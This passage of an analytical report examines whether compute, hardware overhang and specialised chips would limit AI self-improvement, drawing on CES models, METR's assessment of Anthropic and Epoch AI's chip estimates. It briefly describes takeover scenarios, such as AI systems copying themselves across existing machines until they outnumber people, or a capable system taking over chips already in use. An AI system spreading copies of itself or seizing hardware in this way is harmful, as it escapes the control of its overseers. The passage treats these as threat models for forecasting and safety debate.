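The data are too weak to decide this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took less than 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending that year, which suggests that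 the true proportion is very different. A constant error in the proportion would matter little, but a proportion that changed over time would distort both results. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

Whitfill returned to the question with Tom Cunningham in a research note from METR (2026). They listed shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments among the things that could make an acceleration fizzle out. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

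### Why compute may matter less than the formula suggests

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, closer to zero than most economic estimates. One reason is that those estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Another is that they tend to measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, labour and capital seem to replace each other more easily, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Human organisations may take decades to do this, but Davidson suggests fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work within days or weeks.

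The formula can fail badly over a large range. Suppose an economist had fitted it when people calculated with abacuses, using equal weights and a ρ of −0.4. Because the formula limits the gain from increasing either input alone, it would predict that the same number of people with unlimited computing power could make progress at most 5.7 times as fast. This is absurd for research that depends on calculation, since nobody could train even a small language model with an abacus. The abacus-era formula would also imply that people are now so scarce relative to compute that ten times as many researchers would make research almost ten times as fast. A formula fitted with equal weights today predicts that they would make it only 2.4 times as fast. The result depends on the year in which the economist sets both inputs to 1, and there is no obvious reason to choose the present.

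This is a reason to doubt precise ceilings, but it doesn't show that compute is unimportant. Some research is impossible without enough compute, as the abacus example illustrates.

Davidson also objects that the estimates account for the number of workers but not their ability. A factory gains little from a brilliant machine operator, but research depends heavily on talent. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee at their company instead of the median one. The median answer was six times. This is a guess from a very small group, but it is slightly above the ceiling of 5.7 for unlimited labour, even though it only covers the range of human ability.

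He also replies that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If those experiments are useful, better software increases both inputs to research.

A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the previous decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, as training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This is good evidence that the number of near-frontier experiments did not strictly limit progress. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the number of chips stopped growing, because the numbers of smaller experiments and of researchers both grew throughout that decade.

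There may also be ways to improve AI that need few large experiments, such as better tools for existing models. In the CES formula, the scarcest input holds back the whole process, but Davidson points out that a laboratory with several routes to better AI needs only one that avoids the bottleneck. He also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour.

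He nevertheless gives only a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. He expects compute to have little effect early on but to become a serious constraint after software has improved by a few factors of ten. The early period may be short, since with a thousand times as much labour, progress at a ρ of −0.2 is already only a third as fast as at a ρ of 0.

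### Choosing better experiments

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, released the *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The model treats talent as a separate factor, calculating the pace of research by multiplying experiment throughput by research taste. Throughput is how many experiments a laboratory runs, which depends on its compute and on the labour of writing code. Taste is the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

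If compute stays constant, faster coding soon stops increasing throughput, because the chips are already busy. Taste can still improve. If it grows in proportion to A^m, where A is algorithmic efficiency, then research on a constant stock of chips speeds up or slows down according to:

growth rate ∝ A^(m−β)

This condition has the same form as the one for acceleration in the simpler models, with m in place of λ. Whether growth accelerates now depends on how much better the AI becomes at choosing experiments, and no longer on the number of AI researchers. If β is 0.25, each doubling of efficiency reduces the growth rate by about 16%. To offset this, the same doubling has to let the AI learn about 19% more from each experiment. The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where the AI's taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments, improves by more than enough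 to offset the reduction.

This is a more plausible way around a compute shortage than a huge number of average researchers, but there is little evidence about m. The survey of eight researchers suggests that taste matters a great deal among people, but it doesn't show how fast taste improves as AI gets more efficient. Taste also can't improve forever, because an experiment yields a limited amount of information, however well a researcher chooses it.

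### Gains that depend on scale

All of these models assume that an algorithmic improvement is worth the same at any scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

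They first removed important improvements from small models to see how much extra compute the models then needed. These improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements described in the literature contributed less than another factor of ten, so the total gain was under 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress when they compared models of different sizes. Before 2017, leading language models often used a design called the LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. Nearly all of today's large models use the transformer, which can process many words at once. The researchers found that the transformer's advantage grows with training compute. After allowing for this, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of which came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

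Suppose a new design reduces the compute needed for training by a factor of 10 at today's largest scale, and this factor grows in proportion to compute to the power of 0.2. On a training run 1,000 times larger, the same design would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 40 (1,000^0.2 ≈ 4). Researchers would record a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency although nobody had improved the design. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the factor would stay at 10.

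Past algorithmic progress would therefore have been smaller on a fixed stock of chips, even with just as many new ideas. Estimates of r, the measure of whether software progress can sustain itself, would be too high if they relied on that progress. Davidson and Houlden's reduction from 3 to 1.7 allowed for a similar effect, but it may not be enough if most gains came from scale. They chose the size of the adjustment by judgement, and it was already large enough to determine whether r ended up above or below 1.

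However, a laboratory doesn't necessarily need more chips to discover a design that improves with scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage by training fairly small models of several sizes and extrapolating. AI researchers could look for new designs in the same way, and a company that already has hundreds of thousands of chips could use whatever they found at its existing scale. Methods that show no advantage until a model is very large would be harder to discover, because small experiments would give no reason to pursue them.

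### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct recent evidence about bottlenecks comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR had access to benchmark scores, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents, and that it conducted about 15 interviews. The scores covered three unreleased models, the last of which finished training in September or October, The Indian Express reported. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models.

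METR's best estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled, close to the 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores, but it said the true factor could be closer to 1.3 or 3. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the usual explanation, was not the cause.

METR found no major bottleneck in the coming year from algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data. This finding bears most directly on the bottleneck argument, but it is also one of the hardest to check. METR had little confidence in it because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests for data, and removed the bottleneck analysis from the roughly 100-page report before METR published it.

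Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against the strictest bottleneck views. On those views, more labour should have made little difference, because compute growth had not sped up. He still considers a later bottleneck plausible, and only slightly changed his view of how much compute limits research.

The CES formula supports this caution. With equal weights and no extra compute, doubling the pace of research takes 4 times as much labour if ρ is 0, 4.5 times if ρ is −0.2, and 5.2 times if ρ is −0.4. METR's data can't distinguish between these labour requirements, even though the corresponding ceilings range from 5.7 times the original pace to infinity. A ρ of −1 fits poorly because the ceiling would be exactly 2, and Anthropic would need unlimited labour to reach it. One doubling can rule out a very low ceiling, but it gives little evidence of where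 a higher one might be.

It may reveal even less if Anthropic was also using more compute for experiments. METR's confident statement was about training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research:

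software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the pace requires about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays the same (2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5), but only twice as much if compute doubles too. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50%, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%. By a rough calculation, AI's share falls to 44% if labour accounts for 55% of what METR attributed to AI.

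This argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and there is no public record of how its experiment compute changed month by month. AI may also have helped indirectly by giving the company a reason to buy more compute, but that would not help a laboratory that could not get more chips.

METR did not study such a laboratory. Its finding that training compute did not grow faster than before is compatible with very rapid growth, and Rodriguez says that Anthropic was definitely using more compute. The difference matters because progress came from hardware as well as software. Recent estimates of a tenfold yearly gain in effective compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency suggest that each contributed about half. Suppose this was true of Anthropic before October 2025, and that training compute kept growing at the same rate afterwards. Software progress must then have become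 2.8 times as fast to make total progress 1.9 times as fast:

0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9

If Anthropic's stock of chips had stopped growing in October 2026, progress would have dropped at once from 1.9 to 1.4 times the old rate, a fall of about a quarter, because the 0.5 that came from adding chips would have disappeared. Compute for experiments would also have stopped growing, which would have slowed software progress unless AI researchers kept getting better at using the experiments they had.

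## How much spare hardware a newly capable system would find

A laboratory that has stopped adding chips may still have far more of them than one copy of its newest AI system needs. It could run thousands of copies as soon as the system worked, without waiting for more chips to be made. The size of this surplus partly determines how suddenly a capable system would start to speed up research.

### What counts as an overhang

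AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a hardware overhang as a situation in which people can use large amounts of existing hardware to run powerful AI as soon as the software exists. In the opposite case, the hardware is still expensive when the software arrives, so powerful AI systems stay rare for a while.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips and its first highly capable system runs on ten. The overhang is the other 990 chips, which is enough for 99 more copies. People often use the same word for other reasons why AI might grow quickly:

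- Room for better algorithms. If researchers later halve the number of chips that each copy needs, the laboratory can run 200 copies, but the second hundred come from software. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* combines the two ideas by defining an overhang as new algorithms making far better use of existing computing power.
- Money. The laboratory might be able to pay for another 1,000 chips, but somebody has to make them or give them up first.
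- A backlog after a pause. If a government stops AI development for several years while chip factories keep working, developers can train much larger models as soon as the ban ends. These models do not exist yet, whereas an overhang in AI Impacts' sense is hardware for running a system that does.

*Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends avoiding the term or defining it every time. Its author asked friends what it meant, and the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. This definition isn't useful, because how much hardware is enough depends on the algorithms.

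### If the software comes early or late

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the claim that cheap, powerful hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. Their answer depends on whether hardware or software is the last thing to fall into place. Anders Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

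1. More hardware makes an AI system more powerful, because it can run faster, run at a larger size, or run as more copies.
2. Hardware keeps getting cheaper, whether or not anyone has written the software for human-level AI.
3. If the software comes early, the first system will need nearly all the hardware that its developers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, so the system's power can grow only about as fast as the supply of chips.
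4. If the software comes late, hardware will already be much cheaper than one system requires. The developers can run many copies at once, and the jump in capability will be sharp.

Suppose a project can afford to run only one human-level system today, and the price of computing halves every two years. If the software isn't ready for another ten years, the same budget will pay for 32 copies, and after 20 years it will pay for 1,024. Sandberg concludes that people who are pessimistic about software should expect AI to arrive late and suddenly, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

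He thought in 2010 that software was probably the bottleneck, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights that had to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year would probably not beat 1,000 working for ten. But much of the progress since then has come from methods that improve as developers add compute. As a result, the best software has tended to use about as much hardware as its developers could get, which looks more like the early case.

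The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wider audience. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, described a "computing overhang" that would let AI systems copy themselves across existing machines until they outnumbered people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, uses a simple equation, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

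rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard that is. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project can grow many times larger just by buying machines.

Bostrom therefore doubts that faster hardware progress is good. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he expects a larger overhang to leave people less time to respond and make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI system can reach. It would also give small projects, which he thinks are less likely to be careful, a better chance of success. The one effect he counts in its favour is that a faster transition is more likely to leave a single power in charge instead of several competing ones.

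Critics reply that developers would not leave useful hardware idle. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that any promising AI system would already be running near the limit of available hardware, and that an overhang requires researchers to "leave money on the table". This is a good objection to a surplus that builds up unnoticed over decades, but a weaker one to a surplus that appears every time a developer finishes training a model.

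### Copies on the training cluster

Shulman and Sandberg's early case assumes that running the first capable system takes nearly everything its developers have. Today's developers do spend close to their limit, but much of the money goes on training and experiments, and one copy of a finished model needs only a small fraction of the hardware that trained it. A rough calculation shows how many copies the training cluster could run. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generating text, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust each weight. Suppose that:

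- the laboratory trained the model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds
- the cluster is only a quarter as efficient at generating text as it was at training, because memory speed holds it back
- each copy writes 50 tokens per second.

The calculation is then:

3 × 30 trillion ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 10.4 million tokens per second at training efficiency
10.4 million ÷ 4 ≈ 2.6 million tokens per second in practice
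2.6 million ÷ 50 ≈ 52,000 copies

The number of copies a cluster could run depends on how long it took to train the model, but not on the model's size, because a larger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. A smaller cluster that took 200 days to do the same training could run only 26,000 copies.

A different method gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running instance needs a few dozen. At 50 GPUs per instance, a cluster of 50,000 could run 1,000 instances. If each instance handles 100 conversations at once, the cluster runs 100,000 copies.

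Some published figures are much higher. Tom Davidson, in an interview excerpted in *Counting AGIs*, spoke of 3 million copies of GPT-5 running in parallel and 30 million of GPT-6. Under the assumptions above, a tenfold increase in copies would require ten times as many training tokens in the same number of days. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that a leading company would be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. That projection relied on large gains in algorithmic efficiency as well as spare chips.

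Even an early system would therefore run as many copies, which weakens Shulman and Sandberg's third premise. It is less clear whether the copies would cause a sudden jump. A laboratory that already runs 50,000 copies of its old model can replace them with 50,000 copies of the new one, and if the new model is only slightly better, the change will be small. The jump is large when the new model can do something important that no earlier model could do. As a comment on the AI Impacts blog puts it, one training run could then take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the weights being able to run many copies. The copies would also have to share the chips with experiments.

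### How much of the world's compute the leading laboratories use

A company could also look for spare hardware outside its own data centres. How much it would find depends partly on how many of the world's AI chips the leading laboratories already use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. OpenAI used about 10–15% of those in operation.

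Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five laboratories in December 2025:

| Laboratory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

These add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the total if 16 million were working and 51% if only 12 million were. The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. But no single laboratory or model comes close to using most of the world's compute. At 35% utilisation, 16 million H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 25 hours, if they could all work together.

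Very little of the remaining hardware is idle, however. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and the hourly price of a GPU had risen by about 30% earlier in the year. A company with a much better AI system would have to outbid those using the chips for advertising, video generation or other language models. It might well be able to, since such a system could earn a great deal of money. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which had about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone had about a quarter as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

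The quickest source of extra chips is inside the company. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so it could have nearly doubled its research compute by no longer serving them. Taking over every working AI chip in the world would have given it about nine times as much compute as it had. These are one-off gains, and much smaller than the thousandfold surplus in the example of software that arrives 20 years late.

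The surplus outside the leading companies is also shrinking. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production, as in Shulman and Sandberg's early case.

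Until then, an early arrival may be less gentle than the argument suggests. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson points out that if powerful AI is easy to build, the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's chips when it becomes possible. Developers could then scale up quickly just by taking a larger share. In a simple version of his model, without any help from AI, the effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year while that share is rising, and about 2.5-fold a year once it can't rise further. This growth comes from spending more money, so it is slower than copying a finished model onto chips the company already controls.

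### What happens without a surplus

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the effects of a lack of spare hardware. In his model, improvements amplify one another when a quantity called the reproduction number is above 1. This number is closely related to the loop strength that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. The model's two milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, and superintelligence, meaning far better performance on the same tasks.

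Burtsev measures physical headroom as the compute available when the software for AGI is ready, divided by the compute needed to run it. A headroom of 8 means there is eight times as much as necessary. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that the supply grows at a rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28%. In one of his scenarios the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 for a while, and with unlimited hardware AGI arrives after 12.9 years and superintelligence after 24.7. The delays in this table follow from his equations:

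| Headroom | Delay to AGI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none |
| 2 | none | about 4 years |
| 0.75 | about 1 year | about 8 years |

Headroom matters much more when software improves quickly. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months. With a headroom of 2 and the same growth in supply, nobody would have enough compute to run the superintelligence for almost 16 years. If supply tripled every year, as the world's stock of AI chips did in 2025, it would still take three and a half years. The headroom would have to be about 90 for hardware to cause no delay in this scenario.

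Burtsev chose these numbers as illustrations, and nobody knows whether superintelligence would need 100 times as much compute as AGI, or less than AGI needed at first. His model assumes that software keeps improving even when there isn't enough hardware to run it, so a shortage delays deployment but doesn't change the reproduction number. In a real laboratory, an AI system can't do research without enough hardware to run it, so for a given compute requirement, the model probably underestimates how much a shortage would slow self-improvement.

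### AI that needs little hardware

Some researchers expect the surplus to be enormous because they expect a different kind of AI. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like the human brain, thinks such a system could need far less hardware than today's language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky also thinks AI could run on much less. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that there is a lot of room for improvement, because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. At 100 watts per person, the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI's data centres had at the end of 2025 could have powered 19 million human bodies.

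If a newly capable system ran on a single H100, the hardware in operation at the end of 2025 could have run at least 12 million copies. This surplus would exist whether the software came early or late by Shulman and Sandberg's reckoning, because the world long ago passed the amount of hardware needed.

The comparison with the body shows that intelligence can run on very little energy, but not that better software could achieve this on existing chips, since some of the brain's efficiency may come from the physical workings of its cells. The main objection is that the new algorithm would probably not appear suddenly, because partial versions would already be valuable and companies would have found and scaled up some of them first. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* considers the possibility that the right algorithm does not work at all until it is complete, but points out that the discovery,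 not the spare hardware, would then explain the sudden jump.

The history of language models offers little support for a sudden discovery of this kind. The largest efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues identified, the switch to the transformer, helped developers with a lot of compute the most. AI also becomes cheaper to run gradually. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, which would be roughly 2,200-fold over three years. Many more companies could soon afford to run a system that only a few can afford today, but the expensive version would have come first and given people some warning. A new algorithm that is much more efficient from the start remains possible, though it would have no clear precedent in modern AI.

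### Whether racing ahead keeps the overhang small

If late software leads to a sudden jump, developing the software sooner is one way to avoid it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. As quoted in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that shorter timelines were more likely to lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". He thought a slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt. The essay adds that OpenAI's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. On this view, if people keep using chips as they arrive, they face a series of small shocks and learn from each one.

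The same reasoning makes some people wary of a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* imagines a worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that lasts five years and then ends completely. If hardware keeps improving in the meantime, developers can immediately train with far more compute than before, and several years of progress may arrive almost at once. How much depends on what happens to chips during the ban:

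| During the five years | Stock of AI chips at the end |
|---|---|
| The stock keeps tripling every year | 243 times as large |
| Spending stays flat, and chips get 30% more cost-effective each year | about 9 times as large |
| Nobody adds any chips | unchanged |

The middle row assumes that the stock had tripled in the year before the ban and that no chips wear out. At the fourfold annual growth that OpenAI managed in 2024 and 2025, a 243-fold increase equals about four years of normal scaling, and a ninefold increase about a year and a half.

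The first row seems unlikely. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, according to AI Impacts. Companies would therefore have much less reason to build either if they couldn't use them to develop better models, though existing models would still need chips, which could sustain some demand. AI Impacts also expects investors and skilled staff to leave a banned field. It doubts that governments would lift a ban completely, since temporary restrictions tend to last or to leave stricter rules behind.

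AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause paused progress and rapid catch-up followed. The closest case was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, then rose quickly for two years when drivers started using jet engines developed for aircraft, but did not quite return to its earlier trend. According to one reply on the AI Impacts blog, most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This objection is a fair reason not to rely too heavily on the historical cases, but it doesn't address the point about demand for chips.

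A pause also doesn't make AI more capable than it would otherwise have been. Without it, developers would have had at least as many chips on the same date, and would have been using them all along. The pause replaces several years of gradual progress with several years of waiting, followed by a faster rise in capability. Whether this is safer depends largely on what people do during the pause.

In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares call racing suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to make AI safe. They argue that using up the world's chips would not prevent a jump in capability. An AI system that needed a large part of the world's compute might be clever enough to find much better algorithms and chip designs, and thousands of faster systems could soon follow. If the system needed that much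 hardware only for training, the chips would be free to run copies of it as soon as training finished. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a rapid series of increasingly capable systems would teach people how to make AI that reliably cares about what its designers want.

The point about training is hard to dispute, and the copies calculation supports it. The point about better algorithms depends on whether software progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which remains uncertain. The last point conflicts with OpenAI's experience that capable models help safety research, although both could be true if models improve faster than researchers can learn from them.

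Yudkowsky and Soares also note that Altman went on to build dramatically more computing hardware. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* puts OpenAI's compute deals in 2025 at up to $1.5 trillion. A more efficient system could take over these chips even if they were already in constant use, although a defender could argue that chips in constant use are not an overhang. Anyone who fears a large surplus therefore has a reason to want slower growth in chips as well as faster software. Sandberg suggested deliberately slowing hardware progress in his 2010 post, and then asked who would want to.

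Opponents of a pause have to assume that the chip stock would keep growing quickly during it, that the ban would end abruptly, and that the extra years would do little for safety. Supporters have to assume either that chip growth would slow or that the pause would last until researchers could handle whatever the accumulated hardware makes possible. A short pause depends less on these assumptions, because even if the stock kept tripling every year, it would grow only 1.7-fold in six months. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom finds that under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. During that pause, the laboratory would have a finished system and enough chips to run many copies of it, so the plan's safety would depend on the laboratory not running them.

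## Whether specialised chips speed up self-improvement more than general-purpose ones

A laboratory that can't get more chips may be able to get better ones. The argument that a self-improving AI system would progress faster on specialised hardware has four premises:

1. A specialised chip does more work per dollar or per joule on its target calculation.
2. The self-improving system keeps needing that calculation.
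3. The chip arrives in time to be useful.
4. That calculation is what limits research.

All four conditions have to hold. A chip could be a hundred times more efficient and still do little to speed up research if the researchers had changed their methods by the time it arrived, or if they spent most of their time waiting for something else.

### From CPUs to TPUs

Neural networks benefited greatly from moving off general-purpose processors. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

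In 2013, Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as many data centres. It responded by designing the first TPU, which could run trained models but not train them. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compares the TPU with a CPU and a GPU of the same period on six of Google's models. The TPU was about 15 to 30 times as fast as either, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. Control circuits took up only 2% of the chip, which left room for 65,536 units that multiply and add. The GPU was barely faster than the CPU in this test because users were waiting for answers, which left it too little time to collect enough requests to keep its arithmetic units busy.

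The gap was much smaller a few years later. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) found in *TPU v4* that Google's fourth-generation TPU was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 GPU, while the A100 used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. Both chips entered service in 2020 and were made with the same generation of manufacturing technology. Multiplying the speed and power ratios shows that the TPU did about 2.2 times as much work per joule on each of the two tests that have figures for both.

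GPUs caught up by adding their own blocks for multiplying matrices. Some of the TPU's remaining lead in energy efficiency probably came from the size of its multiplication grids. Each grid is 128 units wide and uses each number it fetches 128 times, while the A100's smaller blocks use each number four times.

### What a specialised design still adds

A new chip usually combines a new design with newer manufacturing, which makes it hard to tell how much the design contributed. *Defying Moore*, a study in Communications of the ACM, tries to separate the two. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process with smaller transistors. The study estimates that moving a chip from 12nm to 3nm would make its arithmetic about 14.5 times as fast. But a language model also spends time waiting for data from memory, and smaller transistors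 don't shorten that wait. In one case that the study uses to represent language models, arithmetic takes 64% of the running time, memory transfers take 26%, and short steps that leave most of the chip idle take 10%. If those short steps become 2.6 times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

This is an application of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that don't get faster limit the benefit of speeding up the rest.

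To measure the effect of design, the researchers simulated a specialised chip called Galileo on the old 12nm process. It was 2.5 times as fast as the 7nm A100 at running models and 2.2 times as fast at training them. Compared with the 5nm H100, it was 1.4 and 1.1 times as fast. Its lead would presumably be larger if the chips were all made on the same process. The researchers estimate that moving from 12nm to 7nm makes a chip 1.6 to 2 times as fast, so a 7nm Galileo might be 3.5 to 5 times as fast as the A100. However, nobody has built Galileo, and in simulation it was slower than the H100 at training BERT, an early transformer and the closest thing in the tests to a modern language model.

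GPU makers have continued to specialise. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Blackwell generation sped up matrix multiplication much more than the exponential function, which a transformer uses to decide how much attention to give each earlier word. The exponentials then took up a substantial share of the time, so Nvidia doubled their speed in the next version, Blackwell Ultra. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) tested that version and found that faster arithmetic did not speed up the whole attention calculation by the same amount, because other steps now took up more of the time. In one test on long texts, the newer chip, which had four fewer active cores and a slightly lower top clock speed, was slightly slower than the old one, at 2,945 trillion operations per second against 2,998 trillion. A specialised chip in 2026 therefore competes with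 GPUs whose designers have spent several generations fitting them to the transformer.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how much room is left. OpenAI designed it only for inference. In OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the company compared it with Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three openly available models, using each chip's rated power:

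| Model | Work per watt at peak throughput | Fastest speed for one user, in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.9 times as much | 1,459, against 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 times as much | 700, against 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5 times as much | 694, against 182 |

Not all of Jalapeño's advantage over Blackwell comes from specialisation. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) points out that Jalapeño also has a newer type of memory, and considers Nvidia's Rubin, which has the same type, a fairer comparison. Shan, Xie and Nanos, who watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, report that Jalapeño still produced more per megawatt than Rubin and about the same per dollar. Rubin's figures, unlike Jalapeño's, also benefited from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check at once. But the tests used single requests of about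 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000. AI agents doing research have much longer exchanges, which put more strain on the rest of the system.

Jalapeño is also fairly general-purpose. It runs many kinds of language model, and OpenAI's engineers got it to play the video game Doom. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, called the chip "a very general purpose device", according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. A chip can therefore be up to about twice as efficient without being designed for a particular model.

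### Ten times or a thousand times

Much larger gains might be possible with a chip designed around one method. In an online discussion, one participant expected custom chips for some future form of AI to be 10 to 1,000 times as fast, because GPUs had been 5 to 10 times as fast as CPUs, and TPUs 15 to 30 times as fast as the hardware Google had used before. Including better software, they estimated a total speedup of 100 to 400 times. Another participant was willing to bet that the speedup would be less than 10 times over the hardware other major AI companies would be using.

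The optimist's multiplication is doubtful, because the first TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as both the CPU and the GPU. The two participants also had different baselines in mind. Against a modern GPU, the TPU v4 and Jalapeño results fit the sceptic's bet. But the optimist was also thinking of single-purpose chips, whose estimated speedups are far higher.

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that builds the weights of GPT-OSS 120B into the metal wiring of 16 chips. It estimates from a detailed layout that the design would produce 249,960 tokens per second, 5,555 times as many as an H100, and 1,047 times as many tokens per joule. The speed ratio implies that the H100 produces only 45 tokens per second, which is typical for serving one user. A GPU serving hundreds of users at once would produce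 many more tokens per second in total.

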